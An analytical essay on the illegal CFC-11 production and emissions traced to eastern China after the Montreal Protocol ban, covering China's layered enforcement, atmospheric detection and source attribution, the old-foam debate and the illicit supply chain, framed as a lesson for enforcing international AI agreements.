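# The limits of central enforcement in China: illegal CFC-11 emissions and what they imply for AI commitments

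## The Montreal Protocol, CFC-11 and China's levels of government

CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is an ozone-depleting gas that manufacturers once used widely to blow insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, banned its production worldwide from 2010, apart from small exempted amounts. Emissions should then have fallen every year, but they began to rise in 2013. In *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) estimated that emissions averaged about 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, 13,000 more than in 2002–2012. They attributed about 60 per cent (±40 percentage points) of the increase to eastern China and concluded that the Chinese emissions came from new production and use. Emissions fell again in 2019, the year after atmospheric scientists reported the rise.

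China's government had accepted the ban, taken money to carry it out and announced that it had finished early. Whether Beijing can keep a promise that depends on thousands of firms is now a question for AI too, because an international agreement to limit AI would make Beijing responsible for many scattered developers.

### What CFC-11 does, and why foam makers liked it

The ozone layer, roughly 20 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFC-11 does its damage there because it is so inert lower down. Almost nothing near the ground breaks it apart, so it lasts long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off its chlorine. Two reactions follow:

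Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, transfers it to a free oxygen atom, and comes out unchanged. It can repeat the cycle thousands of times before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

A blowing agent is the substance that fills a plastic with bubbles. CFC-11 was close to ideal for polyurethane, the plastic in refrigerator walls and building panels. *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* (2019), by the treaty's technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, gives the reasons. CFC-11 was cheap, and it was easy to handle because it boils at about room temperature. It also stayed stable for long periods when mixed with the other ingredients, and the foam held its shape and insulated well even at low density.

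Rigid foam mixtures contained up to about 12 per cent CFC-11. Between 4 per cent of that (in appliances) and 25 per cent (in sprayed foam) escapes during manufacture, and the rest stays in the foam's bubbles and leaks out over decades. The gas still held in foam and equipment is called the bank. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, the bank holds about 1.5 million of the 10 million tonnes made before 2010 and will go on leaking for fifty years or more. Some CFC-11 would therefore reach the air even if every factory obeyed the ban, so a measured emission does not by itself prove a violation.

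### The treaty's working parts

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It lists chemicals and sets dates by which countries must cut and then end their production. Rich countries went first because they had caused most of the problem. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, 24 of them made about 90 per cent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the family that includes CFC-11) in 1986. Rich countries had to freeze CFC output in 1989, cut it by three quarters by 1994 and stop by 1996. Developing countries had until 1999 to freeze output and until 2010 to stop. The parties could exempt small quantities for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

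The treaty relies on governments to report their own annual figures on the controlled chemicals, known as Article 7 data. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) notes past problems with the punctuality and verification of these reports, though the UN agencies and the World Bank, which run projects in the countries concerned, provide some confirmation. In *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, published by the American environmental group NRDC, a member of the expert task force on CFC-11 writes that governments do not always see clearly what happens inside their own borders. A ministry can therefore submit a false figure in good faith. The same writer regards measurement of the air as the treaty's main safeguard, and thinks that without it the world would probably never have noticed the CFC-11 problem.

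Money distinguishes the Protocol from most environmental treaties of its time. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999), seven donor and seven recipient countries run the Fund. A decision needs a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. The Stimson Center reports that contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

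Under the Fund's agreements to close chemical plants, a country accepted a falling annual ceiling on production and let independent auditors check its compliance. It had to dismantle the reactors, distillation towers and control equipment so that nobody could use them again. If the country missed a target, the Fund could reduce or withhold payment. The country also agreed not to seek more money from the Fund for the same closures.

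The procedure for countries that miss their targets also emphasises help. An Implementation Committee of ten governments oversees it. A country in difficulty can report its own failure and ask for more time or assistance. Pressure usually comes through publicity, with the committee naming the country and the other parties expressing concern. Parties also restrict trade in the chemicals with states outside the treaty, and the Stimson Center considers that threat a significant reason for governments to join and comply. These arrangements suit a government that wants to comply but lacks the means, but are poorly suited to one that reports zero and wrongly believes the figure.

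### What China promised, and for how much

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991. By 1997, according to the World Bank (2014), it was the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting substances, after a decade in which its consumption grew by more than 12 per cent a year. The Bank listed geographically scattered firms, rising profits from the chemicals and inadequate enforcement among the obstacles at the outset.

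In March 1999 the Fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close all its CFC production capacity, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). The World Bank supervised the work. The trade news site edie reported that the project also included training for all local environmental protection bodies, so the planners evidently did not expect the ministry to manage alone. The closures were part of a larger programme covering foam, refrigeration, fire-fighting chemicals and several other industries, for which the Fund gave $440 million between 1997 and 2013. Firms bid for the money, and contracts went to those that offered the lowest price per kilogram eliminated.

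The agreements set limits for each year. The table gives three of them, as the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists them, in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting power (CFC-11 has a weight of one). The table includes carbon tetrachloride because manufacturers make CFC-11 from it.

| Year | All CFC production | CFC-11 used in polyurethane foam | Carbon tetrachloride used to make CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
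| 2004 | 25,300 | 11,666 | 39,306 |
| 2005 | 18,750 | 9,646 | 28,446 |
| 2006 | 13,500 | 7,164 | 21,276 |
| 2007 | 9,600 | 3,821 | 15,129 |
| 2008 | 7,400 | 3,553 | 11,662 |
| 2009 | 3,200 | 102 | 5,042 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Foam accounted for nearly nine tenths of the CFC-11 that China could use in 2004, so the ban's success depended on the foam industry.

The 1999 plan provided for verified dismantling at 14 named plants with a combined capacity of over 22,500 tonnes. Only two of the 14 had lines for CFC-11; most made the related chemical CFC-12. China also agreed to list its plants making HCFCs, the less harmful successors to CFCs, every year and to make sure that none of them switched back to CFCs. It promised that the State Council, China's cabinet, would issue a regulation by December 2008 making illegal producers forfeit their sales revenue and pay a fine several times as large,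 and that a revised air pollution law would add prison terms a year later. The State Council did not issue the regulation until 2010.

China moved faster than the schedule on CFC production. Chen (2005), in *Shenzhen leads way in phasing out of ODS*, reported that China had pledged to stop making and using CFCs by 1 July 2007, two and a half years early. In June 2007 the national environment agency ordered firms to demolish their CFC equipment by 15 August, according to Mongabay's *China to ban ozone-depleting CFCs* (2007). Officials held a closing ceremony on 1 July. The World Bank reports that the last six plants shut that day, but UNEP's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) reports that five shut and the sixth kept making about 550 tonnes a year for inhalers. National output had been 55,000 tonnes in 1998. The UNEP release dates from the time and is more specific, and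 the discrepancy is tiny compared with the later illegal CFC-11 emissions.

A UN notice, *China Regulates Ozone Depleting Substances*, credited China with half of the phase-out that developing countries had achieved by 2008. Governments reported only 359 tonnes of CFC-11 production worldwide for 2010.

Those figures now look doubtful. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's summary, the treaty's technical experts later concluded that undisclosed production began around 2007, at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year until 2012 and more after that. The estimate is global and does not assign the early production to any country, but it places the start of the cheating at about the time of the closing ceremony, several years before emissions visibly rose.

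### From the State Council to the county bureau

Below the central government, China has provinces, then prefectures (mostly cities), then counties, then townships. A rule about ozone chemicals starts with a law from the national legislature and a State Council regulation that fills in the detail. The environment ministry turns the regulation into quotas, bans and instructions. This ministry was called the State Environmental Protection Administration until 2008, then the Ministry of Environmental Protection until 2018, when it became the Ministry of Ecology and Environment. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes a national leading group on the ozone layer, in which the environment agency leads seventeen other ministries and agencies. The ministry also coordinates with the economic planning, industry and commerce authorities, whose main business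 is growth and exports.

The ministry can do some of the work from Beijing. It caps national capacity for each chemical, and any firm that wants to produce, import or export one needs a quota licence. Yang counts only about 50 legal producers in China, but the users are harder to oversee from Beijing because foam making is an industry of many small and medium-sized firms. Companies must register what they make, sell, use, recycle or destroy with the prefectural, provincial and national authorities, and local environmental and industrial agencies carry out inspections, some of them unannounced. In practice, the ministry's instructions pass through a provincial department and a city bureau to a county bureau, whose staff visit the factory. The results are reported back up the same chain.

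During most of the years when CFC-11 emissions were rising, county environment bureaus took professional direction from the environment bureau one level up, but the county government funded them and had the main say in choosing their directors. The county government also drew revenue from local factories and wanted the jobs they provided. This conflict is central to what political scientists call fragmented authoritarianism, the view that ministries and local governments bargain over policy and alter it beneath a strong centre. In 2016 Beijing began a reform that made county bureaus branches of the city bureau and gave provincial environment departments the leading role in selecting city bureau chiefs. The reform ended county control of the bureaus' budgets, but city governments kept considerable influence, and provinces took several years to carry it out.

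Yang concludes that China's system for controlling ozone-depleting chemicals depends more on administrative measures, such as quotas and registration, than on public or independent monitoring. Such a system works best on firms that have registered. A workshop making CFC-11 illegally does not apply for a quota, so the ministry has no record of it unless a local inspector goes looking for it.

### Three things "compliance" can mean

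Whether China complied with the ban depends on whether compliance means passing a law, enforcing it, or being able to guarantee that no firm breaks it.

China's record on legislation is good, though sometimes late. Feng reported in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* that when the scandal broke in 2018, ministry officials denied any regulatory vacuum and pointed to the controls already in place. They had a point, since CFC-11 was illegal and everyone in the trade had had a decade to learn this.

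Enforcement can be stronger or weaker, depending on how often inspectors visit, what they can detect, and what happens to the people they catch. China's enforcement of the CFC-11 ban was mixed. Auditors verified that the old plants had been dismantled, and legal producers worked under strict quotas. But regulators did not expect anyone to go back to CFC-11, and Yang finds that they lacked the procedures, equipment and appropriate penalties to deal with its return.

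The Montreal Protocol obliges each party to ensure that its national production stays within the limit, and a tonne from an illegal workshop counts the same as a tonne from a licensed plant. No state can guarantee that nobody will ever break the law, so a workable standard is that violations stay rare and small and that the government finds them before foreigners do. China fell short of that with CFC-11, but it kept its standing under the treaty because, as Yang observes, its energetic response allowed it to avoid formal attribution and penalty.

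The guarantee is what matters to the other parties to a treaty, because damage to the ozone layer depends on how much gas is emitted, not on how regulations are worded. How strong the guarantee must be depends on how much cheating the world can tolerate. It could tolerate some with CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that all the unexpected emissions up to 2019 will delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years. An AI agreement might leave far less room for cheating, if a single developer training a dangerous system in secret could defeat its purpose.

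## How scientists detected the CFC-11 emissions and traced them to eastern China

Scientists inferred the CFC-11 emissions from measurements of the air, mostly taken thousands of kilometres away, rather than from measurements at the foam factories. They used samples from remote sites to estimate the worldwide total, and data from stations downwind of industrial regions to find where part of it came from.

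### The global balance

The mass of CFC-11 in the air changes each year by what people emit minus what sunlight destroys. Emissions must therefore equal the observed change plus the amount destroyed:

E = dG/dt + G/τ

Here E is a year's emissions, G is the mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, and dG/dt is the change in that mass over the year (negative while the gas is declining). The lifetime, τ, is the average time a molecule survives. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate it at about 52 years, so the atmosphere destroys roughly 1/52 of its CFC-11 every year.

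Instruments measure the concentration of CFC-11 in parts per trillion, the number of CFC-11 molecules in a trillion molecules of air. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) converts between mass and concentration with a factor of 5.679 × 10⁻³ × 1.07 ÷ 137.4, or 0.0000442 parts per trillion per tonne, so one part per trillion corresponds to about 22,600 tonnes. The 137.4 is the molecular weight of CFC-11, and the 1.07 adjusts for the gas being slightly more concentrated near the ground than in the atmosphere as a whole. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that 100,000 tonnes would raise the concentration by 4.3 parts per trillion, which gives nearly the same value.

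At 228 parts per trillion, about the level in 2018, the atmosphere held some 5.15 million tonnes. Emissions then depend on how fast the concentration was falling (all masses in tonnes a year):

| Yearly fall in concentration | Amount destroyed | Drop in the amount in the air | Implied emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99,100 | 25,800 | 73,300 |
| 1.0% | 99,100 | 51,500 | 47,600 |
| 1.9% | 99,100 | 99,100 | 0 |

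The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 can keep falling for decades even while factories release tens of thousands of tonnes a year, so a slowdown in the decline is the sign of a problem.

The lifetime of CFC-11 is the least certain number in the calculation, with estimates ranging from 43 to 67 years. Using 57.5 years would lower the first two rows of the table by about 9,500 tonnes each, to about 63,800 and 38,100 tonnes, but the difference between them would stay the same. Scientists therefore know the change in emissions better than the total, which matters for the later argument about old foam.

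### The decline slows

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air at 12 remote sites between the Canadian Arctic and the South Pole. About once a week, staff fill pairs of flasks when the wind blows from a clean direction and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Automatic instruments at six of the sites also take samples several times a day. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used these records to announce the rise in emissions.

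Scientists found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or 0.85 per cent, from 2002 to 2012. The steady rate was a little odd, because reported world production dropped from 31,800 tonnes to about 300 over the same years and modellers had expected the decline in concentration to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2. After 2012 the decline slowed, and by 2015–2017 it was only about 1 part per trillion a year. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a factsheet on the paper, gives the expected fall for those years as 2.5 parts per trillion a year.

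Montzka and colleagues applied the mass balance using a simple model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower air of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, to about a quarter above the 2002–2012 average (here and below, ± figures are one standard deviation unless labelled otherwise).

The slower decline could have had a natural cause, but evidence from two similar gases, CFC-12 and CFC-113, counts against one. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and the exchange of air between there and the lower atmosphere varies from year to year. If less air low in CFC-11 came down, the concentration at the ground would fall more slowly even with no extra emissions. But that should also have affected CFC-12 and CFC-113, and neither showed a change as large or as lasting.

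The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also pointed to emissions. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the northern concentration is always slightly higher. This gap should shrink as emissions fall, but it widened from 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 to 2.9 in 2014–2017, according to later figures from Chipperfield and colleagues. Montzka and colleagues calculated that slower mixing could explain the wider gap only if the exchange time between hemispheres had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years, but measurements of two other industrial gases showed that it had changed by less than 10 per cent.

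The first hint of a location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Some of the air that reaches it in autumn comes from eastern Asia and carries HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent, both of which the region emits in large amounts. These two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. Montzka and colleagues traced the winds backwards and found that the polluted samples had passed over eastern Asia. They used the ratio of CFC-11 to HCFC-22 to estimate regional emissions at 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, but warned that their data could not firmly identify the origin. Stations nearer the source later gave much lower figures.

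To find out how much winds had contributed to the changes in CFC-11 concentration, the scientists ran two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere with reconstructions of the actual weather. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres did not widen. When they included the full estimated increase of 13,000 tonnes, the concentration fell too slowly. They concluded that emissions had certainly risen, but that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate.

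Later work removed most of that doubt. An analysis reported by Chipperfield and colleagues combined NOAA's measurements with those of a separate network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), and corrected each year's emissions for the winds. It put the rise between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017 at 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, the same best estimate as before but with a wider margin of error.

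The winds also help explain why the discovery took so long. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, a regular cycle in the stratospheric winds can distort the apparent year-to-year change in emissions by 6,000 tonnes on average, and by as much as 10,000. That is nearly as large as the rise itself, so scientists had to average over three to five years to be confident that emissions had risen. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and the paper appeared in May 2018.

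A smaller violation of the ban could have gone unnoticed for longer, because total emissions stay level if new production only offsets the decline in leakage from old foam. This may have happened before 2013, since the treaty's technical experts now think undisclosed production began around 2007.

### From Hawaii to Shandong

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations much closer to the source. Gosan is on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma is a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Instruments there measure the air every hour or two. They usually record clean background air, but the CFC-11 concentration jumps while the wind comes from an industrial region.

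At Gosan these spikes stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012. They grew from 2013, and some reached 50 to 70 parts per trillion above the background. Stations in Europe and North America recorded nothing similar.

A spike shows that there is a source upwind. Finding out where it is, and how large, takes inverse modelling, which works back from concentrations and wind data to emissions:

1. The modellers estimate the background concentration and subtract it, which leaves the part due to nearby sources.
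2. For each measurement, a transport model uses weather records to work out where the air had been. It typically does this by following thousands of imaginary particles backwards from the station. The places where they passed close to the ground form the measurement's "footprint".
3. The modellers draw up an initial map of emissions, for example from estimates of industrial activity, and calculate the spikes that it would have produced.
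4. They adjust the map until the calculated spikes match the real ones, allowing for the likely errors in the map, the measurements and the transport model.

The measurements are very accurate. Most of the error in the emissions estimates comes from the transport model and is hard to quantify. Rigby and colleagues therefore used two transport models with different weather data, and four research groups each applied their own inversion method. All four found the increase in eastern China.

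The average estimate of eastern China's CFC-11 emissions rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, an increase of 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year. The increase was greatest around Shandong and Hebei, two neighbouring industrial provinces near Beijing. Emissions from western Japan and the Korean peninsula did not rise significantly.

Rigby and colleagues concluded that eastern China accounted for "at least 40 to 60 per cent" of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions. The range reflects uncertainty about the global figure. One network's data implied a global rise of 17,000 tonnes and the other's 11,000, and eastern China's rise of 7,000 tonnes is 41 per cent of the first and 64 per cent of the second. The later estimate of 60 ± 40 per cent also allows for error in the regional figure. Eastern China might therefore have caused anywhere from a fifth of the increase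 to all of it, though the best guess is still over half.

In *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues checked the result against 135 air samples they collected on the Taiwanese coast. They took the samples each spring from 2014 to 2018, when the wind usually blows from the continent. CFC-11 levels tended to be higher when the air had spent more time over East China (a correlation of 0.495). The correlation was below 0.3 for every other region.

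To estimate the amount, they compared CFC-11 with four other gases that rose along with it in polluted air and whose emissions other researchers had already estimated:

CFC-11 emissions = slope × other gas's emissions × (molecular weight of CFC-11 ÷ molecular weight of other gas)

The slope is the number of extra CFC-11 molecules for each extra molecule of the other gas. This gave CFC-11 emissions of 19,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, a rise of 7,000 ± 5,000 since 2008–2011. Rigby and colleagues estimated the same rise, but the two estimates are not fully independent. The emissions figures for two of the four comparison gases came partly from Gosan data. Adcock and colleagues also had no samples from before 2014, so they took the earlier CFC-11 emissions from other studies, including that of Rigby and colleagues. The Adcock samples do independently confirm that air from East China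 carried unusual amounts of CFC-11.

### What the stations could not see

Plumes thin out as they travel, so a station can usually locate emissions only within about 1,000 kilometres. Anhui, Beijing, Hebei, Jiangsu, Liaoning, Shandong, Shanghai, Tianjin and Zhejiang, which together hold about 35 per cent of China's population, were within range of Gosan and Hateruma. Most of China's territory was out of range, including Guangdong, a major manufacturing province in the south. Rigby and colleagues used "eastern China" to mean the area they could observe, and a similar rise in Guangdong or Sichuan would not have shown up in their results.

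China had a suitable station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, but according to Chipperfield and colleagues, local contamination made its CFC-11 measurements unavailable from mid-2011, about a year and a half before emissions began to rise. Since 2010 a Chinese network has also collected air samples in flasks once a week at seven sites, but weekly sampling is generally too sparse for detailed regional estimates. The evidence against eastern China therefore came almost entirely from stations outside mainland China. This made the evidence hard for anyone in China to suppress, but coverage depended on the location of neighbouring islands. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the research team write that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

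The networks also provide little data on emissions from South America, most of Africa or large parts of Asia. Researchers took 175 air samples from an aircraft over northern India in summer 2016 and estimated that the whole country emitted about 1,700 tonnes a year, too little to have driven the global rise. Emissions from the United States fell to about 4,500 tonnes a year by 2014. Perhaps 40 per cent of the increase still has no known source. Chipperfield and colleagues think emissions probably also rose somewhere the networks don't cover. This remainder could have come from the rest of China or from another country, and given the margins of error it may not exist.

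The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of CFC-11, whereas the stations detect emissions. Much of the gas escapes where workers mix and apply the foam, which may be far from the plant that made the CFC-11. A plume from Shandong therefore shows that CFC-11 was entering the air there, but not who made it or in which province or country. Someone had to visit the factories to find that out, as undercover investigators did in 2018.

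### Old foam or new production?

The other possible source was the bank, the CFC-11 still held in old refrigerators and buildings. If that gas was escaping faster than expected, emissions could rise without any new production.

Montzka and colleagues thought it unlikely that leaks from old products explained the rise in emissions. Old products worldwide would have had to leak twice as fast within about a decade, going from 3.5 to 7 per cent of their remaining CFC-11 a year, by NOAA's figures. If a wave of demolition were the cause, it should have started in the rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions were falling.

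Rigby and colleagues could make a more specific case because they had figures for one region. Chipperfield and colleagues set it out in three steps, with some later evidence added:

- **The Chinese bank was too small.** An earlier estimate put it at 54,000 tonnes for the whole country in 2013. Eastern China alone emitted 56,000 ± 7,000 tonnes over the next four years.
- **The leakage would have had to speed up too much.** Even if the bank was much larger than that, its rate of release would have had to increase about tenfold in five years. No known change in demolition or scrapping comes close.
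- **Related gases changed too.** Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, also rose in eastern China after 2012, and old foam would not cause that.

The argument based on the size of the bank is weakened by uncertainty about how quickly foam releases CFC-11. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier Chinese estimates assumed that foam loses 10 per cent of its CFC-11 during manufacture and the rest evenly over the next twenty years. If foam holds the gas for longer, more was left in 2013 than those estimates suggest.

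Liu and colleagues built their own model on this point. It follows the CFC-11 in each type of product from manufacture through use to disposal, for every year from 1950 to 2100. The share of products still in use after t years is

exp[−((t + 0.5)/u)^β]

where u sets the typical lifespan and β sets how closely the products' ages at disposal bunch together. For insulation boards the global averages are u = 50 and β = 6. With those values, 95 per cent of the boards are still in place after 30 years, 75 per cent after 40, 35 per cent after 50 and only 4 per cent after 60. Very little happens for three decades, and then most of the boards reach the demolition crews within about twenty years. Boards from the boom of the 1970s would therefore start to come out in large numbers in the 2010s. If breaking them up releases much of their gas, emissions from the bank could rise for a time even as the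 bank shrinks.

Previous studies had assumed fixed lifespans of 25, 50 or 75 years for this kind of foam, so the timing was partly guesswork. Evidence from Europe also gives Liu and colleagues some support. Other researchers detected elevated CFC-11 emissions over Belgium, the southern Netherlands, northern France and western Germany in 2013–2021, and there is no evidence of illegal production there.

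Liu and colleagues modelled global emissions assuming no unreported production and estimated an average of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, with a 99 per cent range of 26,000 to 56,000. The atmospheric estimate is 69,000 ± 10,000 tonnes a year, which is 26,000 more than their central figure and 13,000 more than their upper bound. They conclude that other researchers have overestimated unreported production.

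Under a more extreme assumption, banks could account for all of the world's CFC-11 emissions, but this would do little to explain why emissions rose suddenly in 2013 or why the increase was largest around two Chinese provinces. In the model, products containing about 65,000 tonnes of CFC-11 reach the end of their lives each year. Published estimates of how much then escapes range from 20 to 100 per cent, and the extreme assumption is that all of it does. Uncertainty about CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime also affects the estimate of total emissions more than it affects the evidence for the date and location of the increase.

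Liu and colleagues give separate results for China, where they expect banks (CFC-11 still held in existing products) to matter more. Most of China's CFC-11 foam went into appliances, which wear out sooner than buildings and release more of the gas at disposal. Their estimate of emissions for the whole country rises from 8,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 11,000 in 2014–2018. They regard this increase as consistent with the atmospheric trend, though slightly smaller.

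That assessment is too favorable to the model. Its increase of 3,000 tonnes for all of China is less than half the 7,000 tonnes that the stations detected from nine provinces and cities. The ranges around the model's two estimates (4,000 to 13,000 and 5,000 to 13,000 tonnes) overlap so much that the model is compatible with no increase. The model fits better with another atmospheric estimate cited by Liu and colleagues, in which national emissions peaked at 13,900 tonnes in 2017.

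The model fits the end of the episode least well. It estimates that China's emissions fell only from 11,000 tonnes in 2017 to 10,000 in 2019, whereas the stations recorded a fall of about 10,000 tonnes in eastern China alone after the government's crackdown. Inspections of foam factories would not have reduced the number of old refrigerators that households threw out.

Chipperfield and colleagues, writing four years before Liu and colleagues, concluded that bank releases had not caused the global increase. The newer model is a good reason to be less sure how much CFC-11 old foam emits worldwide, but it does not overturn the conclusion about eastern China. Liu and colleagues accept that unreported production took place.

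Researchers still disagree about how much CFC-11 was produced, which is harder to work out than how much was emitted. Only about 25 to 45 per cent of the gas escapes during production and foaming, so an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year could mean 29,000 to 52,000 tonnes of production. The middle scenario in Liu and colleagues' paper assumes 135,000 tonnes of unreported production worldwide in 2013–2018. For eastern China alone, Chipperfield and colleagues report an estimate of 118,000 tonnes, with a range of 74,000 to 165,000. These two figures are fairly close, and the main disagreement is with the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's worldwide figure of 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes.

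Liu and colleagues prefer the lower figure partly because Chinese inspectors found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in 2018. This is weak support, because the inspectors could have missed such use.

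## Why foam factories used a banned chemical and who supplied it

Undercover researchers and newspaper reporters found CFC-11 in Chinese foam factories within weeks of the first scientific paper. By June 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a charity that investigates environmental crime, had identified eight factories in four provinces that used the gas, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. In July the agency's *Blowing It* reported that 18 companies in ten provinces used it and described the practice as common across the industry.

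### Undercover calls and a visit to Xingfu

The agency's researchers looked for companies on online trading platforms and posed as buyers, according to Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs*. They contacted 25 firms that made rigid foam or its ingredients. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reported that 21 replied and 18 of those admitted using CFC-11.

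*Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Illegal CFC-11 Use* (Perry, 2019), a presentation by the agency's climate campaign leader, identifies the 18 as 17 manufacturers and one seller of blowing agents. Researchers visited four factories in Hebei, where three claimed to use CFC-11 in over 90 per cent of their products and the fourth in 70 to 80 per cent. Four makers of flexible foam, the soft kind in mattresses, denied using it. It is unclear whether the 21 include these four. Their denial is plausible because flexible foam makers already had a very cheap legal blowing agent, dichloromethane.

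Later in 2018 a laboratory tested foam samples from three of the companies. It found CFC-11 in all three and no trace of two legal alternatives. This confirms that those firms used CFC-11, as they had said, but three samples are too few to establish how much of their output contained it.

The companies were not a random sample. Firms that advertise online and talk freely to an unknown buyer may be bolder than most, and a salesman may exaggerate what he can supply. China's delegation to the treaty talks that July called the evidence uncorroborated. According to Yang, the delegation reported that first checks on 19 firms the agency had named found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, while nine were still under investigation and one was awaiting test results. These checks were only weeks old, and at least one firm had told the agency it usually got advance warning of inspections.

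New York Times reporters Chris Buckley and Henry Fountain found similar evidence without posing as customers. They went to Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory, told them that he and many other small manufacturers had used CFC-11 until recently. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," he said. He also said that nobody had told him until the previous year that it damaged the atmosphere, and that nobody had come to check. Officials closed his factory during the interview. Pulse also ran the article, under the title *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*.

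The reporters also found written evidence from the government. A Shandong environment office had described "quite vigorous" illegal production in 2016. A year later Shao Changying, the provincial official in charge of compliance, wrote that foam makers were still using a large volume of illegal CFC-11. Shao had no product to sell or campaign to promote, so Shao's statement is probably the best evidence that the problem went well beyond 18 companies.

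### From carbon tetrachloride to insulation

The supply chain for CFC-11 starts with carbon tetrachloride, an unavoidable by-product of making two common industrial chemicals, dichloromethane and chloroform. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel puts the usual minimum at about 5 per cent of output, and an operator can raise that share to 15 per cent without major changes to the plant. The operator must then sell the carbon tetrachloride for an approved use, such as making other chemicals, or destroy it.

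China's capacity to make these chemicals grew by 750,000 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2016. At full output, the added capacity alone would yield at least 37,500 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes 1.14 to 1.25 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so this would be enough for at least 30,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

To make CFC-11, the producer reacts carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride over an antimony catalyst, which swaps one chlorine atom for fluorine:

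CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

A legitimate plant does this continuously, with pumps, automatic controls and purification equipment. The Panel describes a much cruder batch plant. Workers feed it from drums and cylinders, control it by hand and skip most of the purification. The product is too impure for most uses but good enough to blow foam. Such a plant can operate in rented premises, needs little capital and might make 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year. The authorities shut one in Shandong that had made 1,102 tonnes between November 2011 and October 2012, and whose waste had killed fish at nearby farms.

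Small plants may not have supplied all the CFC-11. The Panel estimates that new production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year would explain the rise in emissions. Making that much would take at least 20 of the largest hidden plants or as many as 700 of the smallest, so the Panel also considers large factories that legally make refrigerants and could switch some capacity to CFC-11. One such factory could make tens of thousands of tonnes a year, but its owner would be risking a profitable legal business. These factories also normally produce some CFC-12 with the CFC-11, and scientists did not see a comparable rise in CFC-12. A skilled operator of a small plant, by contrast, can make almost pure CFC-11.

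The lower production estimates make the small plants more plausible as the main source. The middle scenario of Liu, Duan and colleagues comes to about 22,500 tonnes a year, which a dozen of the largest hidden plants could supply. Investigators have not established who made most of the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* points out that the illegal plants the authorities found could not account for the estimated production.

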